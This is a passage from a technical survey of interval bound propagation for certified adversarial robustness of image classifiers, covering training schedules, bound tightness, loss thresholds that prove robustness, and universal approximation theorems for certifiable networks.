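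The weight $\kappa$ starts at 1 and falls while $\epsilon$ rises. The high starting value keeps the network fitting the data while the interval loss is still a poor guide, and a final value above zero preserves some clean accuracy. Gowal and colleagues tried final values of 0 and 1/2, kept the better result, and report that 1/2 works well on all their datasets. Kaulen and colleagues describe the same method with $\kappa$ falling to 0, so the final value seems to be a matter of tuning.

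IBP training can be sensitive to the schedule for $\epsilon$. When Morawiecki and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ 2.5 times faster on MNIST, training no longer converged. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, even with the original schedule, their version of IBP trained for more than 100 passes through the data without certifying any test images, although its clean error had fallen to about 20%. The hidden-layer intervals stayed under control in successful runs but not in the failed MNIST run. Adding a penalty on the squared width of every layer's intervals made training faster and more stable.

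Gowal and colleagues, by contrast, call IBP stable and found consistent results across ten training runs on MNIST. Both findings can be right, since a method can be repeatable with well-chosen settings and still fail with slightly different ones. IBP also needs a slow schedule, so training takes more compute than a single step suggests. Gowal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training took 3,200 passes through the data on 32 specialised processors.

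### The 2018 results

Certified-training papers often report verified error (100% minus certified accuracy), the share of test images the verifier could not prove robust. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, Gowal and colleagues reduced the best published verified error for a single model from 19.32% to 8.05%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they reduced it from 78.22% to 67.96%. At 2/255, their verified error was 49.98%, higher than the 46.11% that Wong and colleagues had already reported with tighter bounds.

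These numbers were an advance in 2018, but the CIFAR-10 network misclassified 50.51% of the test images before any perturbation and was certified on fewer than a third of the test set. Later methods have improved both figures.

IBP also required little enough computation to try on ImageNet, with the photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and a perturbation radius of 1/255. The verified error was 93.87%, compared with 99.9% for a classifier that always gives the same answer. The IBP network was the first with a meaningful certificate on this dataset, although it classified only about 16% of the unaltered images correctly, compared with 51% for an ordinarily trained network.

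### How tight the bounds became

For the final certificates on the smaller datasets, Gowal and colleagues used a complete solver instead of IBP, running it for up to ten minutes on each test image. If the solver ran out of time, they tried a faster relaxation, and if that also failed, they counted the image as an error. They then checked how many images IBP could certify alone.

| Dataset and test radius | Error found by PGD | Verified error, solver | Verified error, IBP alone | IBP minus solver |
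| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.11% | 2.23% | 2.92% | 0.69 points |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 3.90% | 4.48% | 4.53% | 0.05 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 6.12% | 8.05% | 8.21% | 0.16 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 10.34% | 14.88% | 15.01% | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.09% | 49.98% | 55.88% | 5.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 65.23% | 67.96% | 68.44% | 0.48 |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 32.46% | 37.60% | 39.35% | 1.75 |

At a perturbation radius of 8/255, the solver certified only 48 more CIFAR-10 images out of 10,000 than interval bound propagation, which takes two passes through the network. At 2/255, the solver certified 590 more. Training at a small radius does less to keep the network's intervals narrow, so the interval bound misses more images that the solver can certify.

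The last column probably makes IBP look somewhat better than it is. Because of the time limit, the solver's figure is only an upper bound on the true error, which lies somewhere between the PGD and solver columns. For MNIST at 0.4, those columns differ by 4.54 points, representing examples on which neither an attack nor a proof succeeded. The table shows that IBP came close to the best proof available in ten minutes, but does not show that it came close to the true error. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP did come fairly close to the true error, since its figure can be at most 3.21 points too high.

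### What it means for a network to adapt

The interval formula is the same for every network, so the bounds can only get tighter if the weights change. A high interval loss can mean that a network is vulnerable or merely that its bounds are loose. The loss doesn't separate these two causes, so training reduces both. In a small network with two inputs, Gowal and colleagues found that the computed box began far larger than the region of outputs it enclosed and shrank towards it during training.

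Mao and colleagues measure tightness as the width of the smallest box that contains the outputs, divided by the width of the IBP box. A value of 1 means that IBP is exact, and the hand-worked network scores 1/2 over its whole input range. These are their results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Tightness at 2/255 | Tightness at 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 0.001 | 0.007 |
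| IBP | 0.803 | 0.977 |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, IBP's intervals for the PGD-trained network were about a thousand times too wide. This helps explain why verifiers certify almost nothing on such networks, even when the networks resist attacks well.

The measurement applies to boxes so small that no ReLU switches on or off inside them, so it misses the kind of error in the hand-worked example. Mao and colleagues compared it with exact calculations on small networks. On MNIST, the two differed by at most 0.5% up to the training radius of 0.05 and by 2.2% at twice that radius.

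The effect of IBP training on the weights is easiest to see in a network with two affine layers and no activation between them. An input can affect an output along several routes, one through each hidden neuron, and the strength of a route is the product of its two weights. If there are two routes, with strengths 3 and −2, raising the input by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, because the routes partly cancel. IBP adds the absolute values of the strengths, so it allows for a change of 0.5. The bound is exact only if, for each input and output, all nonzero routes between them have the same sign. IBP training therefore pushes the network away from solutions that rely on cancellation.

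That restriction uses up some of the network's capacity. Gowal and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of their IBP networks had many weights close to zero, and they recommend larger networks to compensate. The restriction also makes IBP of little use for certifying a network already trained in the ordinary way.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

If looseness is the problem, training with a tighter bound should work better. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* by training the same MNIST network with several bounds and then certifying it at a radius of 0.3. They also measured each bound's tightness by how much it could certify on an ordinary network across a range of radii.

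| Bound | Tightness score | Certified accuracy after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The tighter methods track how neurons depend on the input. DeepZ, for example, encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. In the hand-worked network, its upper lines are $h_1 \le (x+1)/2$ and $h_2 \le (1-x)/2$. Adding them cancels $x$ and gives $s \le 1$, which is the exact answer, without any splitting.

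Jovanović and colleagues prove that a strictly tighter bound could never do worse if training found the best weights. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP but performed worse, so training with hBox must have failed to find the best weights. Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties that make a bound hard to train on.

One is discontinuity. CROWN chooses the lower line for an undecided ReLU according to which end of its input interval is further from zero. For an interval from −1 to 0.99, it uses the constant 0. If a tiny change in the weights moves the upper end to 1.01, it switches to the line $x$, and the lower bound at the left end drops from 0 to −1. The loss can jump as a result, and the gradient does not reflect this jump. hBox and CROWN-IBP (R) also have such jumps.

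The other is sensitivity to the weights. In DeepZ, the slopes of the lines depend on the endpoints of the interval, which depend on the weights of earlier layers. Following the lines back through the network multiplies these slopes together, so a small change in the weights can alter the loss in a complicated way. IBP's bounds change continuously and much more simply as the weights change.

The explanation fits the results well, but they cover only five bounds. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the tighter bounds and found that improving one property often made another worse. A tight bound is still just as useful once the weights are fixed, so a developer can train with IBP and use the slower verifier only for the final check.

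## When a low interval loss implies robustness to the strongest attack

An interval loss below $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ on a single image proves that no attack inside the perturbation set, however strong, can cause an error on that image. A low average interval loss over a dataset limits the share of images that can be vulnerable.

### The threshold for one image

The interval loss is $\ln(1 + \sum_{c \neq y} e^{-\underline{m}_c})$, where $\underline{m}_c$ is IBP's lower bound on the true class's lead over rival $c$. If the loss is below $\ln 2$, the sum is below 1. Every term is positive, so each is also below 1, which means $\underline{m}_c > 0$ for every rival. The true class therefore stays ahead of every rival throughout the perturbation set.

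The same steps give $\underline{m}(x) \ge -\ln(e^{\mathcal{L}} - 1)$, so a lower loss guarantees a larger margin. The margin is at least 2.25 when the loss is 0.1 and at least 4.60 when the loss is 0.01.

With two classes the threshold is exact, but with ten, an image whose loss is between $\ln 2$ and $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ may or may not be certified. If the lower bound on the true class's lead is 0.5 for each of the nine rivals, the loss is 1.87 and the image is certified. If the bound for one rival is −0.1 and the others are far behind, the loss is only 0.74 and the image isn't certified. At a loss of 2.30 or more, at least one bound must be zero or negative, so the image isn't certified. Computing the loss requires the bounds, so it is better to check their signs directly.

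This argument works with any sound bounds, not only intervals. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) used the same reasoning with a tighter enclosure, a convex set containing every output that a perturbation could produce. On MNIST, they trained a network whose error rate is provably below 5.8% under any attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1.

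### The threshold for a dataset

Suppose $n$ images have a mean interval loss of $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$. Each uncertified image contributes at least $\ln 2$ to the total and no image contributes less than zero, so

$$\text{uncertified share} \;\le\; \frac{\bar{\mathcal{L}}}{\ln 2}.$$

A mean interval loss of 0.07 leaves at most about 10% of the images uncertified, and a mean of 0.35 leaves at most about half. At 0.693 or above, the inequality guarantees nothing. It usually overestimates the number of uncertified images, because it covers the case where every uncertified image has a loss of exactly $\ln 2$, and many will have much higher losses.

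To certify all $n$ images this way, the mean must be below $\ln 2 / n$, which for 10,000 images is about 0.00007. A mean of 0.0001 allows a total loss of 1, which is enough for one image to be uncertified.

The inequality also gives a lower bound on the mean interval loss of real networks. For Gowal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, IBP failed to certify 68.44% of test images, so the mean interval loss over the test set was at least 0.47. For their MNIST network at 0.1, it failed on 2.92%, so the bound is only 0.02.

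A low mean interval loss can imply good worst-case performance because each image's interval loss already bounds the loss under its worst perturbation. The mean only has to be low enough to rule out a high loss on any single image, which for 10,000 images requires a mean below 0.00007. Inferring worst-case performance from an average over perturbations is far harder. In the Lipschitz argument for random sampling, the share of bad perturbations had to be below about $10^{-1850}$.

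Gowal and colleagues' training loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary loss on the unaltered image, with weight $\kappa$, and the interval loss, with weight $1-\kappa$. The ordinary loss is never negative, so the interval loss is at most the total divided by $1-\kappa$. At $\kappa = 1/2$, a mean total of 0.07 allows a mean interval loss of 0.14, which raises the bound on the uncertified fraction from about 10% to about 20%. At $\kappa = 1$, where training begins, the total is only the ordinary loss and gives no information about robustness. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) uses the same mixture but puts $\kappa$ on the interval loss, so the divisor is $\kappa$.

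### A high interval loss does not prove vulnerability

The small network worked through by hand earlier is robust, with a true margin of at least 0.5, but IBP's lower bound on that margin is −0.5. The network's interval loss is therefore 0.97, which is above the threshold.

The gap between the interval loss and the highest loss at any real input can be arbitrarily large. Multiplying both logits by 100 leaves the network's predictions unchanged and makes the true margin at least 50. The IBP bound becomes −50 and the interval loss about 50, while the highest loss at any real input is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$.

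The gap between interval bounds and actual robustness can be nearly as extreme in trained networks. De Palma and colleagues trained three CIFAR-10 networks for a perturbation radius of 2/255, with losses that give the interval bounds little weight. IBP certified none of the 10,000 test images on any of the networks, so every image had an interval loss of at least $\ln 2$. A complete verifier proved between 61.65% and 63.78% of the images robust, depending on the network.

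### What the proof assumes

The threshold is valid if the bounds are sound, the input box covers the whole perturbation set, the radius is at least as large as the adversary's, and the calculation uses the deployed network. Its validity also depends on exact arithmetic, but computers round their results.

A certificate computed at a larger training radius still holds at a smaller test radius. The box for 0.4 contains the box for 0.3, and interval bounds never get tighter when the box grows, so an MNIST image certified at 0.4 is also certified at 0.3. A certificate at a smaller radius, such as 2/255, does not guarantee robustness at a larger one, such as 8/255.

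A training log's average loss over one pass through the data doesn't meet the requirement of an identical network, because the weights change after every batch and the average mixes results from hundreds of networks. De Palma and colleagues also randomly flip and crop the CIFAR-10 training images, so the loss applies to these altered versions, not the stored originals. Their networks contain BatchNorm layers, which rescale each neuron using the mean and spread of its values. During training, those statistics come from the current batch of attacked images. At evaluation, they come from both original and attacked images, so the network computes a slightly different function.

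The remedy is to fix the weights, switch the network to the mode in which it will run, and compute the bounds again.

### From training images to new ones

A certificate covers only the box around one image. A network could have an interval loss near zero on every training image and still be vulnerable on most new images, because these almost never fall inside the boxes around the training images. The developer therefore has to compute new certificates on labelled images not used in training.

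Each of those certificates is a proof, but the share of test images certified is only an estimate of the share in the wider population. Mao, Balauca and Vechev's IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had a certified accuracy of 35.28%. With 10,000 independent test images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 34.3% to 36.2%. Even if a verifier certified all 10,000, the uncertified share of the population could be up to about 0.03% at the same confidence level. A system that processes billions of inputs could therefore still fail many times.

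These intervals assume that nobody used the test images to choose the settings. De Palma and colleagues say they tuned the settings for their main results on the evaluation sets, which they describe as seemingly standard practice in the field. The effect looks small in their case. When they tuned one method on held-out training images instead, its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 63.70%, compared with 63.78% when tuned on the evaluation set. The same method's certified accuracy also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.29 points at 8/255.

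In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) address loss on new data differently, by analyzing the training algorithm. An algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the loss of the network it produces, and stable algorithms have a small average gap between training loss and loss on new data. The paper proves stability using bound propagation, mostly IBP. It computes a range for every weight throughout training, and together these ranges contain every network that could result from replacing up to $k$ of the $n$ examples. The spread of losses across the ranges bounds how much the replacements can change the loss.

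The observed dataset might be unusually stable, so the method also has to consider datasets that somebody could have drawn instead. It takes the largest stability bound over all of them, after multiplying each by $e^{-\beta d}$, where $d$ is the number of examples that differ from the observed data. If $B$ is the result, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{expected gap} \;\le\; B \exp\Big(\beta\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}} + \tfrac{n\beta^2}{8}\Big).$$

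At the paper's default of $\beta = 1/\sqrt{n}$ and 95% confidence, the exponential factor is about 3.9 for any $n$.

In principle, the loss in this theorem could be the interval loss. The expected training loss plus the bound on the gap, divided by $\ln 2$, would then limit the expected share of new images that are not certified. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker do not do this, and the result would bound an average over possible training sets, not the share for one particular trained network. The weight ranges also widen with depth and training time, sometimes until the bound is useless. The paper's image and language tests use a small network and classification heads on top of existing models. For an IBP-trained image classifier, certifying held-out images is simpler and probably gives a much tighter bound.

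### Certificates while the network is in use

A deployed network receives images without labels, so nobody can compute the true class's margin. Wong and Kolter instead use the predicted class and check whether any other class could score higher within the perturbation set. If none can, the prediction is constant throughout the set.

This is enough to rule out a successful attack of the permitted size. Suppose an adversary produced the received image by changing an original image by at most $\epsilon$. The original is then within $\epsilon$ of the received image, so the certificate covers it and the network gives both the same class. The attack therefore did not change the predicted class, although that class may be wrong for both images.

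A system that flags every uncertified input would therefore catch every adversarial example within the radius, but it would also raise false alarms. The IBP network with 35.28% certified accuracy had a clean accuracy of 48.51%, so the system would flag at least 13% of unaltered test images even though the network classifies them correctly.

### Losses between the attack and the bound

Training on the full interval loss costs a lot of clean accuracy, so many newer methods use a loss somewhere between the attack loss, measured at a point that an attack found, and the interval loss. De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if a single parameter $\alpha$ moves it continuously upwards from the attack loss at $\alpha = 0$ to the interval loss at $\alpha = 1$. They propose three such families. MTL-IBP averages the two losses:

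$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MTL}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{interval}}.$$

CC-IBP averages the leads over each rival before calculating the loss. With $m_c(a)$ for the true class's lead over $c$ at the attacked point $a$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CC}} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{c \neq y} e^{-(1-\alpha)\,m_c(a) \,-\, \alpha\,\underline{m}_c}\Big).$$

Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses, which amounts to

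$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Exp}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}^{\,1-\alpha}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{interval}}^{\,\alpha}.$$

SABR, an older method from *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022), shrinks the box instead. It first runs PGD to find a point with a high loss. It then places a box of radius $\lambda\epsilon$ around that point, shifts the box if necessary to keep it inside the perturbation set, and computes the interval loss over only this small box.

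A network with one input shows which of these losses can still prove robustness. Let the true class's logit be 20 and its only rival's logit be $25\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, with $x$ between −1 and 1. At $x = -1$ the rival's logit is higher by 5, so the network is vulnerable. But if PGD starts at $x = 0.5$, the gradient is zero, so the attack stays there and finds a margin of 20. IBP correctly gives a lower bound of −5 on the margin. With $\alpha = 1/2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the losses are as follows.

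| Loss | Value for this vulnerable network | Proves robustness on one image if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval loss | 5.01 | below $\ln 2$ |
| MTL-IBP | 2.50 | below $\alpha \ln 2$ (0.35 here) |
| CC-IBP | 0.0006 | no threshold works for $\alpha < 1$ |
| Exp-IBP | 0.0001 | no threshold works for $\alpha < 1$ |
| SABR | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | no threshold works for $\lambda < 1$ |

A low enough MTL-IBP loss also implies robustness, because the attack loss is never negative and so the interval loss is at most $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MTL}}/\alpha$. If the total loss on an example is below $\alpha \ln 2$, the interval loss is below $\ln 2$, which proves robustness on that example. Over a dataset, the share of uncertified examples is at most the mean MTL-IBP loss divided by $\alpha \ln 2$.

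That guarantee can be valid but useless when the threshold is very low. De Palma and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but to 0.004 at 2/255, where the threshold is only 0.0028. Even a low total loss can be far above that threshold. At 2/255, an image with an attack loss of 0.1 and an interval loss of 20 would have a total loss of 0.18, which is 65 times the threshold.

In CC-IBP, a large lead at the attacked point can outweigh a negative bound. In the example, a lead of 20 and a bound of −5 average to 7.5. Raising the true class's logit and the rival's weight together leaves the bound at −5 and pushes the loss as close to zero as desired. Exp-IBP fails for a similar reason, because multiplying the interval loss by a tiny attack loss gives a product close to zero. If the lead at the attacked point is known to be at most some $M$, a CC-IBP loss below $\ln(1 + e^{-(1-\alpha)M})$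 does imply robustness. This threshold is 0.0067 for $M = 10$ and $\alpha = 1/2$.

A low SABR loss implies that the network classifies every point in the small box correctly. At $\lambda = 0.05$, which Müller and colleagues use in some CIFAR-10 experiments, that box fills about one part in $10^{3997}$ of the perturbation set. If the attack always found the true worst point, a box of any size around that point would be enough to establish robustness over the whole set, but so would the point alone. Müller and colleagues state that the method does not generally give a sound bound over the whole set. In their CIFAR-10 training at 2/255, the bound is not sound even over the small box, because they multiply the interval limits by 0.8 before each ReLU.

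*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP with the KL divergence between the network's probabilities on an attacked image and those of an adversarially trained teacher network on the original image. This divergence is also never negative, so a total loss below $\alpha \ln 2$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the interval loss, again proves robustness to the strongest attack. The paper describes recent leading methods as optimising unsound approximations of the worst-case loss. This is true of MTL-IBP in the sense that its value can be lower than the worst-case loss, but dividing that value by $\alpha$ gives a sound bound.

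### Bounds that hold on average over random weights

*Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Deep Neural Network Training* (Alsubaihi, Bibi and colleagues, 2019) uses "expected bounds" to mean an average over networks with random Gaussian weights, not over perturbations. The method handles an affine layer, a ReLU and another affine layer as one block. If the upper limit on a neuron's input is at least zero, the method treats the ReLU as passing every input unchanged. Otherwise it sets the neuron to zero. The block is then affine, so its exact interval is easy to calculate.

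Alsubaihi and colleagues prove that these limits enclose the true ones on average over the random weights, for large inputs. The proof also assumes that the true range lies within some number of standard deviations of the average output. For a particular network, the limits can fail to enclose the true ones.

In the hand-worked network, for example, the two hidden neurons receive $x$ and $-x$. Both inputs can be positive, so the method passes both on unchanged. The output becomes $x - x = 0$, and the computed interval contains only zero, while the true range is 0 to 1. If the true class's logit is 0.5, the computed worst-case margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47, well below $\ln 2$. But at $x = 1$ the rival's logit is 1, so the network misclassifies the input.

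The same failure can happen after training, though it seems less common. Alsubaihi and colleagues compared their intervals with exact ones on 100 MNIST images, using a small trained network. At radii of 0.01 and 0.02, their intervals always contained the whole true range. At 0.03, they covered 97% of that range on average and 63.5% in the worst case. They were also about 15 times narrower than IBP's, which makes them attractive for training. However, the MNIST training runs used radii from 0.1 to 0.4, far larger than the radii in this comparison, and the paper measures the robustness of the resulting networks only with PGD.

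### Why these networks need a separate verifier

A training loss doesn't have to prove robustness if somebody verifies the trained network afterward. SABR and the losses from De Palma and colleagues all rely on this. To verify each image, De Palma and colleagues try IBP first, then CROWN, then branch and bound for up to 30 minutes. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each stage could certify for their MTL-IBP networks.

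| Radius | $\alpha$ | IBP alone | Better of IBP and CROWN | Branch and bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | 0.004 | 0.00% | 51.35% | 63.24% |
| 8/255 | 0.5 | 34.64% | 34.64% | 35.44% |

At 8/255, half of the training loss's weight is on the interval bounds, and those bounds certify nearly every image that branch and bound certifies. At 2/255, the weight is so small that the intervals stay loose, and someone who checked only the interval loss would conclude that nothing had been proved.

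Müller and colleagues found the same pattern by shrinking SABR's box. As $\lambda$ fell from 1, the accuracy that IBP could certify dropped quickly, while the accuracy that a complete verifier could certify rose at first and then declined. They suggest that the more accurate networks rely on interactions between neurons that interval bounds don't capture but stronger verifiers can.

Even a small amount of interval training makes the verifier's search much easier. In Müller and colleagues' tests at 2/255, interval bounds left 65.5% of ReLUs undecided in a PGD-trained network, 3.67% in a SABR network and 1.18% in an IBP network. The verifier has to branch on undecided ReLUs, so the SABR network is much closer in difficulty to the IBP network than to the PGD-trained one.

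The training loss doesn't need to be a close estimate of the worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues estimated the worst-case loss on held-out CIFAR-10 images by running branch and bound for 15 seconds per rival class. The value of $\alpha$ that made the training loss most accurate often didn't give the best combination of clean and worst-case loss. With the best settings, the training loss was higher than the branch-and-bound loss at 2/255 and lower at 8/255.

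## Whether interval bounds can be tight enough

Interval bounds can be useless on a robust network, as they were on De Palma and colleagues' networks for 2/255. But the bounds depend on how a network computes its answers as well as on the answers themselves, so a different network might give the same answers and have tight bounds. Some theorems guarantee that such a network exists and others rule it out. These results are compatible because they differ in how tight the bounds have to be.

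### The same function from two networks

Take a function that equals 1 for $x \le 0$, falls in a straight line to 0 at $x = 1$ and stays there. Two small ReLU networks compute it exactly:

$$n_1(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad n_2(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)\big).$$

For $x$ between 0 and 2, the true outputs fill $[0, 1]$. On $n_1$, IBP computes $1 - [0,2] + [0,1] = [-1, 2]$, which is three times as wide as the true range. On $n_2$, it computes exactly $[0,1]$. The second network has only one route from input to output, so there is no dependence between neurons for IBP to ignore, and each ReLU cuts off one end of the interval.

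Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, use this function to explain why the classical universal approximation theorem doesn't settle whether interval bounds can be tight enough. The theorem guarantees that for any continuous function there is a network as close to it as desired, but that network might resemble $n_1$.

### A certifiable network for every continuous function

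Baader and colleagues prove a stronger version. Let $f$ be a continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and let $\delta > 0$ be any slack, however small. Then there is a ReLU network $n$ whose interval bounds are nearly exact on every box $B$ in the region. If $l$ and $u$ are the lowest and highest values of $f$ on $B$, and $n^\sharp(B)$ is the interval that IBP computes, then

$$[\,l+\delta,\; u-\delta\,] \;\subseteq\; n^\sharp(B) \;\subseteq\; [\,l-\delta,\; u+\delta\,].$$

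Suppose the sign of a single output decides between two classes, and $f$ is at least 0.5 everywhere in an image's perturbation set. With $\delta = 0.25$, IBP's lower bound is at least 0.25, which certifies the image.

The construction has four steps.

1. Cut the range of $f$ into horizontal slices of height $\delta/2$. Each slice contributes nothing where $f$ is below it and its full height where $f$ is above it, so the slices add up to $f$ minus its lowest value.
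2. Lay a grid over the inputs, fine enough that $f$ changes by at most $\delta/2$ between neighbouring grid points.
3. For each slice, find every box of grid points on which $f$ stays above the slice. For each of these boxes, build a bump, a small network that outputs 1 on the box and drops to 0 before the next grid points.
4. Add up the bumps for each slice, clip the total at 1 and multiply it by $\delta/2$. Then add the slices together.

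The clipping in step 4 limits each slice's error to that slice's height. On an input box where $f$ ranges from $l$ to $u$, slices well below $l$ return exactly their full height, and slices well above $u$ return exactly zero. Slices between $l$ and $u$ do vary over the box. Only the few slices next to $l$ and $u$ can be wrong, so their errors make up the slack.

Step 3 needs a bump for every box of grid points, not only for every cell. If an input box straddled two cells with separate bumps, IBP would compute its bounds as if both bumps could be zero at once. A single bump that covers both cells avoids this.

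One of the paper's examples is $f(x) = -x^3 + 3x$ between −2 and 2, with five slices of height 0.8 and therefore a slack of 1.6. On the interval from −1 to 1, the true range of $f$ is $[-2, 2]$ and IBP computes $[-2, 1.2]$. The upper bound can be below the true maximum because it is sound for the network, which only approximates $f$.

### What the construction costs

By the paper's count, a bump for $m$ inputs uses $6m - 1$ ReLUs, or 18,431 for a CIFAR-10 image. The main obstacle is the number of bumps. Even a grid with three points per colour value (0, ½ and 1) has six possible intervals for each value, counting single points, so each slice can have up to $6^{3072}$ boxes, a number with 2,391 digits.

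Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues extend the theorem to almost every activation function in use, including the sigmoid and tanh, in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020). They start from any increasing function that levels off at both ends and multiply its input by a large number to make it nearly a step function. Subtracting one step function from another gives a one-dimensional bump, and a further step function combines these bumps into a bump over a box. For ReLU networks, this construction reduces the number of neurons by a linear factor, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

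Wang and colleagues also give a reason to think that there is no fast way to turn any given network into one with tight interval bounds. Their argument uses the problem of estimating a network's lowest and highest outputs to within $\delta$, when its inputs and its output all lie between 0 and 1. At $\delta = 1/2$ this is trivial, because 1/2 is a good enough answer for both. For any smaller $\delta$, they prove that the problem is strictly harder than the NP-complete problems, under the standard assumption that coNP is not contained in NP. A fast conversion method would solve this problem, because one could convert the network and then run IBP once.

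This rules out a fast general converter, but not training a certifiable network from data, because a trained network only has to fit the data and doesn't have to reproduce a given function.

### Three points on a line

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove a result that seems to contradict all this. Suppose three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, are labelled negative, positive and negative. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier could be robust around each of them at every radius below 1. But no ReLU network of any size or shape lets IBP prove this robustness for all three points at every radius below 1.

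IBP's bounds can be too loose even for the small network worked through by hand earlier, which computes $|x|$. Subtracting its output from 1 gives a function with the right sign in every region, but around the middle point at radius $r$, IBP's bounds are $[1 - 2r,\, 1]$. The lower bound is positive only for $r$ below ½, so IBP certifies half the radius it should.

A different network does better, but none reaches the end. The proof takes three steps.

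1. The output is negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right, so by continuity it is exactly 0 at −1. The same argument makes it 0 at 1.
2. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a network gives the same output at several points, some box strictly inside the smallest box around those points has interval bounds that include this output. Here, that means an interval $[a, b]$ with $-1 < a \le b < 1$ whose bounds include 0.
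3. Some radius $r$ below 1 gives an interval $[-r, r]$ that contains $[a, b]$. Interval bounds never get tighter when the box grows, so the bounds for $[-r, r]$ also include 0, and IBP cannot certify the middle point at radius $r$.

The argument relies mostly on the general result in step 2. Any function that rises and then falls takes the same value twice, so IBP must lose some precision on every network that computes such a function.

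### Why both theorems are true

The loss of precision can be as small as one likes. Define a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 around a point $a$ over a width of $2w$:

$$S_a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{a + w - x}{2w}\Big)\Big).$$

The ramp has the nested form of $n_2$, so IBP is exact on it. The network $f = 2S_{-1} - 2S_1 - 1$ uses four ReLUs in two hidden layers and classifies all three points correctly. Around the middle point, both ramps are constant until the radius reaches $1 - w$, so IBP is exact up to that radius. Beyond it, the lower bound falls, reaching zero at a radius of $1 - w/2$. IBP certifies the two outer points at every radius below 1.

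With $w = 0.01$, this small network therefore has interval proofs at every radius below 0.995. A smaller $w$ would move this limit closer to 1 and make the ramp steeper, but no choice of $w$ would remove the limit. Baader and colleagues allow a fixed slack, which is harmless when the margin stays above some positive number. Mirman and colleagues require proofs right up to the class boundary, where the true margin shrinks to zero, so they cannot allow any slack.

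Benchmarks fix the radius in advance, so the result with slack is the relevant one for them. It implies that for any finite collection of labelled images in which the perturbation sets of different classes don't touch, some network reaches 100% certified accuracy using IBP alone. At 8/255, the sets don't touch if any two images from different classes differ by more than 16/255 in at least one colour value, as distinct photographs almost always do. One can then choose a continuous function for each class that equals 1 on the perturbation sets of that class and 0 on those of the others, and apply the theorem with a slack below ½.

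Mirman and colleagues present their theorems as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. The three-point theorem cannot explain the gap at a fixed radius, because it does not rule out a certificate at 8/255. But the network with 100% certified accuracy could be an enormous lookup table, and the theorem does not guarantee that it classifies new images correctly.

### The limit for one hidden layer

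A second theorem by Mirman and colleagues applies at a fixed radius, but only to networks with a single hidden layer. Place points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels alternating between −1 and +1, and require the network to output exactly the label at each point. For a radius $\alpha$ of at most 1, no network with one hidden layer can have interval bounds of the right sign around

$$\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$$

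or more of these points. At $\alpha = 0.5$ this is $4 + 5 = 9$, so the row of points from 2 to 18 is already too long. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the limit is 25 points.

In such a network, a ReLU that switches on at some point stays on for all points further in the same direction. Each time the output changes direction, the network needs new neurons whose slopes cancel those of the neurons already on. IBP adds the absolute values of these slopes, so the imprecision builds up towards the ends of the row. With nine points, the absolute slopes of the outward-facing neurons at one end add up to more than 4. Those neurons are on for at least the outer half of the interval around the last point. That half is 0.5 long, so the output interval is more than $0.5 \times 4 = 2$ wide. The rest of the proof shows that the output interval's centre is too close to zero for the interval to stay on one side of zero.

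More neurons in the same layer don't help, but a second hidden layer does. The nested ramps with $w = 0.5$ are constant on each of these intervals, so IBP is exact on $-1 + 2S_3 - 2S_5 + 2S_7 - \dots$. Sixteen ReLUs are enough for nine points. The second layer is needed only for the interval proof, since Mirman and colleagues also construct a robust network with one hidden layer for any set of labelled points on a line.

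### What tighter relaxations can express

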